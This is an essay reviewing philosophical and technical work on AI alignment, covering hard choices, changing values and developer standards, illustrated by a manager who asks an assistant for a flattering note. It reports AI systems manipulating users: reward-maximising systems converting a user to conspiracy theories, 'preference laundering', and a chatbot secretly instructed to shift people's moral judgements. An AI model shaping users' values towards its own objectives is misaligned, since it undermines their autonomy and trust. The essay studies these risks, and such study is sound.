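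Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an argument Chang made in a February 2025 talk against having a machine predict what the committee would say instead of asking it. If a commitment creates reasons, those reasons don't exist until people make the commitment, so a machine that acts on a correct prediction is acting on reasons that nobody has yet. The argument depends on Chang's view of commitment, so anyone who agrees with Kay that commitments don't create reasons can ignore it. People may still have other grounds for wanting to make such decisions themselves.

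In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, the interviewer objects that a machine that ignores parity will go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but a child who always follows them becomes the person they wanted and gives up some of her agency. This is a good reason to let people make important choices themselves, but it doesn't show that the machine would choose badly. The tea and coffee figures are a more direct reply to the objection, because the hard comparisons also made the machine's prediction about an easy one less accurate. The woman took the fragrant tea over the ordinary tea 99 per cent of the time, but the best fit predicted 81 per cent.

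Goodman is more pessimistic than Chang about what machines can do, and he applies the argument to their design. Engineers who want a hiring algorithm to be fair to men and women must first define fairness. They might require that its predictions be equally accurate for both sexes, or that men and women who turn out to be good employees receive the same average score. In general, no algorithm can satisfy all the plausible requirements at once. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before the machine can apply it.

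### Wang's doubts about relying on people

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current AI agents can't identify hard choices. Engineers usually give these agents several objectives and combine them into one score, which can't represent parity. Some agents instead list every option where doing better on one objective would mean doing worse on another, but such a list can include options that are easy to choose between. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake is better as a dessert.

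But Wang doubts that people should always step in. A driverless car may face several hard choices in a minute, and handing each one to the passenger would be dangerous and pointless. The same is true of trading algorithms and some medical and military systems. People have also relied for decades on ordinary software that can't recognise a hard choice, and few have complained. Wang thinks the difference is that AI systems do a wider range of work with less supervision. Wang also thinks some hard choices matter so little that flipping a coin is a fine way to make them, and disagrees with Chang, who would say there is something wrong with choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona that way.

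These objections limit Chang's proposal without refuting it. Unlike a hiring committee discussing two candidates, a passenger in a moving car has no time to deliberate. People could still decide in advance how the car should balance speed against the risk to pedestrians, but they would have to commit to a general policy without seeing the particular cases.

Wang also complains that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means. He points out that a large language model asked about a hard choice can often say that the choice is hard and explain what favours each side. He replies that the model is playing the part of a decision-maker, since it has no stake in the seafood or the architecture. That matters less when a language-model agent books the flight itself. His stronger reply is that researchers studying how language models handle dilemmas haven't separated incommensurable options (his wider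 term for options that are neither better, worse nor equal) from options that are equal or merely uncertain.

It would be hard to train a machine to make this distinction from people's labels, because most people don't make it themselves. But a machine could ask them whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. If they said no, the machine could rule out that the options are equally good, but it couldn't rule out ignorance, since someone comparing two jobs may not know what either job is like.

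Wang suggests that a machine could also recognise a hard choice by using several scoring rules with slightly different weights. If all the rules favour the same option, the machine chooses it, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for value and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 8. One rule gives value a weight of 0.45 and architecture 0.55, and the other reverses the weights. The first rule favours Barcelona by 6.2 to 5.8, and the second favours Lisbon by the same margin. If Lisbon gets slightly cheaper and scores 8.3 for value, the rules still disagree. If it scores 9, both favour Lisbon. So a large improvement settles the choice but a small one doesn't, much as with people. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a machine with too narrow a range would miss choices that people find hard.

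Once an agent has recognised a hard choice, it faces Wang's second problem, which is to resolve the choice by coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Wang thinks that AI agents can't yet revise their own objectives as people do, because human designers set their learning procedures. An agent that could do so might need less help, but its objectives might also drift away from those of the people it served. Chang further objects that if a machine committed itself to Lisbon, the commitment would not be the traveller's, however capable the machine was.

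### What researchers have built

Nobody has yet shown that handing hard choices to people makes a machine serve them better. Flanigan and Si test their ideas on simulated people, Drago and colleagues prove theorems about their rule, and Wang proposes the several-rules design without testing it. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers, roboticists and philosophers are building simplified models, including a recruitment system that flags hard choices. The faculty reports no results from the project.

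The same team is working on an app for personal decisions. A user describes a choice, and the app works out whether it is hard, takes her through the values at stake, and then asks what she might commit to. A useful trial would follow users for a year or so to see whether they kept their commitments, and compare them with people who had made similar choices without the app. It would also have to check whether the order in which the app presented the values affected users' commitments.

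## Whose values a system should serve when people's values change

A machine that learned exactly what someone values today might still have to choose between those values and the ones she will hold in ten years. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes facing this choice when deciding whether to adopt a child. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. His present self might prefer to stay childless, and a later self might prefer being a parent. On this view, serving one person involves some of the same problems as serving a group.

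### A request for flattery

Suppose that in January the manager who wants to give up flattery tells an AI assistant about her ideal of candour. In September her director circulates a weak plan, and she asks the assistant to write him a note calling it impressive. The assistant could try to serve:

- what she wants now, which is the note;
- what she cares about, which includes her staff's trust and keeping her job;
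- the ideal she has adopted, which the note would go against;
- what a later or idealised self would value, which the assistant can only guess.

If people choose their values, candour is her ideal only as long as she keeps choosing it, and by asking for the note she may be giving it up. She may not have noticed that she is making a choice, so Sartre would probably want the assistant to point this out and then leave the decision to her. An assistant that refused because of what she said in January would give her past self authority over her.

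On Frankfurt's view, the assistant should help her find out what she cares about most. If she supports two children on her salary and the director is vindictive, the note may serve her deepest concerns better than honesty would.

A realist would argue that if the plan will waste a year of thirty people's work, she has good reason to say so whether or not she wants to, and the assistant should tell her that. It doesn't follow that the assistant should refuse to write the note, since it may be wrong about what is worthwhile, and it may be valuable for people to run their own lives.

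On Chang's view, the answer depends on whether the manager's other reasons settle the matter. They do if the plan would waste all that work. If the plan is only a clumsy draft by someone who needs encouragement, tact and candour may be on a par. The manager's commitment then gives her most reason to be frank, provided she still has it.

All four views therefore support asking her a short question before writing anything. They differ about what to do if she replies that she has given up on candour. Sartre and Chang would mostly accept her answer. Frankfurt would think she might be mistaken about her own will, and a realist might think she had given up something worthwhile.

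*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tries harder than the manager to bind her later self. She has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The manager has only described an ideal. If an assistant enforced that ideal like Alice's original instruction, it would become a rule the manager couldn't break.

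### When serving people changes them

Asking a question can also influence the answer. If the assistant reminds the manager that she wanted to stop flattering people, she may feel ashamed and drop the request. If it only asks how warm the note should be, she may not think about candour at all. Over many months, an assistant trained to please her might get her used to flattery, which would make her easier to please. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of process "preference laundering", because the system appears to serve the user's wishes while shaping them towards its own objectives.

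Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically by replacing the usual fixed reward function, which scores everything the system does, with one for each of the person's possible states of mind. Each state, written θ (theta), includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the designers have to decide which state's scores count.

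In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first dose and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further dose +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the first two steps cancel out, and converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and no way back to the first. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

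They compare eight things a system could maximise:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's score at each moment | It may convert Bob |
| Her score for everything, given at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Her score for everything, given at the start | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The scores she would have given had the system never acted | It can't help her develop better values than she would have had anyway |
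| Her score at each moment, as long as her values develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her score for the next step only | It may use clickbait |
| The score from one privileged state of mind | Someone has to decide which state is the right one |
| Results that every state of mind scores at least as high as inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

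A system that scores everything by a person's original values can also change those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into writing, and he then hates being a poet. The system keeps him writing because it still scores his life by his original values.

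The last option in the table is the most cautious. A policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) passes if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give. Suppose the manager's flattering self scores the note at +5 and an honest reply at −5, while her candid self does the reverse. If doing nothing scores 0, the assistant can't write either of them.

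Carroll and colleagues also point out that people's reactions to such examples depend on the story as well as the scores. If the example involved physiotherapy exercises that Bob hates until he feels the benefit, instead of conspiracy theories, most people would want the system to persist, even with the same scores. So we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that the most cautious option would often recommend doing nothing. They think systems that people use a great deal can't avoid influencing them, so designers should limit that influence. A system would try to improve a person's well-being under five constraints:

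- It shouldn't increase conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she values, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint has a familiar weakness, because Carlsmith's brainwashed man, who cared only about paperclips, would satisfy it. The third constraint could prevent such a case by limiting how far the system can change him. But it could also stop an assistant from helping the manager through her year of learning candour, which changed her a good deal. For such cases, Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline, such as what a human tutor would have done. They don't specify which baseline to use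 or how large the limits should be, and these choices determine most of what the system may do.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values really do change, and that people aren't just discovering values they always had. In her example, a child who hates violence could grow up to be a pacifist, or come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If either outcome was possible, the child's early feelings did not already contain the adult's values, so a system couldn't learn those values just by studying the child more closely. This doesn't show that the child chooses between the outcomes, since an influential teacher might determine which one occurs.

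In a later part of the same series, Ammann asks which value changes are legitimate. She wants to judge a change by how it came about, without first deciding whether the new value is good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, Daniel's change is clearly legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

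This test explains why it matters whether the manager knows what the assistant is doing. If the assistant gradually makes its drafts more flattering, she could stop it, but only if she notices. The test is less clear about changes that people choose but can't reverse, such as becoming a parent. It also makes legitimacy a matter of degree, so designers would still have to decide how much control is enough.

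Ammann also warns that systems can prevent legitimate changes. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A student who concentrates on grades may lose interest in wisdom. If the manager had asked her assistant to count the faults she pointed out each week during her first two months of trying to be candid, she might never have learned how much honest praise meant to her staff.

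### How much assistants influence people's values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then had five-minute conversations with a chatbot. In half of these, the chatbot followed secret instructions to change their rating of an act they had rated, and in the other half it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

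| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (the same 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

These changes are quite large for five minutes of conversation. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The neutral conversations weren't about the acts, so some of the effect may have come from thinking about the case for five minutes. Participants found both chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion, although nobody asked them directly. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less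 consistently. A new rating of one act is also much less than a new value in Scheffler's sense.

That chatbot was trying to persuade people, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk to value judgements, meaning that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the assistant. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the assistant's confident verdict. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind of distortion, compared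 with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which an assistant had clearly distorted someone's value judgement. It may still have happened, because they could have detected it only if the user said so in the same conversation. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The manager might feel the same about her note to the director.

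Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This is what we would expect from Carroll and colleagues' argument, since developers who train assistants on such ratings may be rewarding influence that users would later regret. Sharma and colleagues add that people may sometimes want to defer to someone else. Among rated conversations, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell why.

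The study assumes that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", and it counts a judgement as distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. This standard makes sense if a woman already cares about loyalty and an assistant talks her out of it. It is harder to apply if her values don't yet settle whether to leave her partner. On Chang's view, she could make the assistant's advice her own by committing to it. The worry would then be how she came to accept the advice, which is closer to Ammann's test.

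### Serving many people

The manager's note also affects her director and the people who would have to carry out his plan. Their values may conflict with hers and may also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work on changing preferences from single users to populations, whose members differ and influence each other.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for serving everyone. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

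The proposal gives ideals a large role because it refers to the people we wish we were. The manager's wish to be candid would count for more than her wish to send a flattering note. But someone else may wish he were more ruthless, and Strawson's man wished for a life of service at one time and a life of action at another. The proposal also assumes that we can find people's values by extrapolating from their present attitudes. If reflection partly creates the values people reach through it, as Carlsmith suggests, there may be no single result. Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as relying on a privileged state of mind, so someone still has to decide how to extrapolate.

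Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against looking for one true morality to put into machines. Even if some people found it, they probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. If they built it into a powerful technology anyway, they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed. He thinks we should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, and he considers three ways to find them:

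- Look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights.
- Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.
- Combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure, although any such procedure has to give up some requirement that seems reasonable.

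Gabriel doesn't need to decide whether values are found or made. He says that developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true. A realist can still object that a fair procedure for choosing principles might settle on bad ones, and Gabriel relies on the value judgement that people are free and equal. He also wants people to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice, but if AI systems shape what people believe, that endorsement may partly result from the systems' influence.

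In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley argues that a machine can't learn human values without a definition of them. He thinks Yudkowsky's proposal is too weak a basis for humanity's survival, and reports that Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Dearnaley wants a scientific theory that explains what people value, why they value it, and when they are likely to be wrong, and he thinks evolutionary psychology can provide one. For example, it could explain why a taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce now harms them.

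On this approach, people discover values as facts about the human species, not as truths that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. It avoids Street's challenge to realism because it doesn't claim that evolution led people to independent truths. But many people now reject some tendencies that evolution helps to explain, such as favouring their own group. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers what follows for AI from arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. Explaining how people came to value something doesn't settle whether they should keep valuing it. Flattering powerful people may well have helped our ancestors, but that gives the manager no reason to give up candour.

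### What developers tell their systems to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to consider a user's immediate request, the deeper goals behind it, and the user's autonomy and long-term well-being. It warns against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It leaves open whether ethics is a matter of universal truth or depends on people's attitudes.

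The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also tell models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. Models should give honest criticism, help users reach their own decisions, and not steer them towards an agenda of the model's own. Under both documents, models should consider more than what a user wants at the moment, but Anthropic's refers more explicitly to what the user would endorse on reflection.

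Neither standard clearly settles whether an assistant should write the manager's note. Anthropic's rules on honesty cover what Claude sincerely asserts, and the note would be the manager's statement to her director. An assistant could therefore write it without lying, but it would still have to consider whether the note was good for her. She has said that she wants to be candid, which is some evidence that she would endorse candor on reflection. But if she had stopped minding flattery after months of flattering drafts, she might endorse those drafts too.
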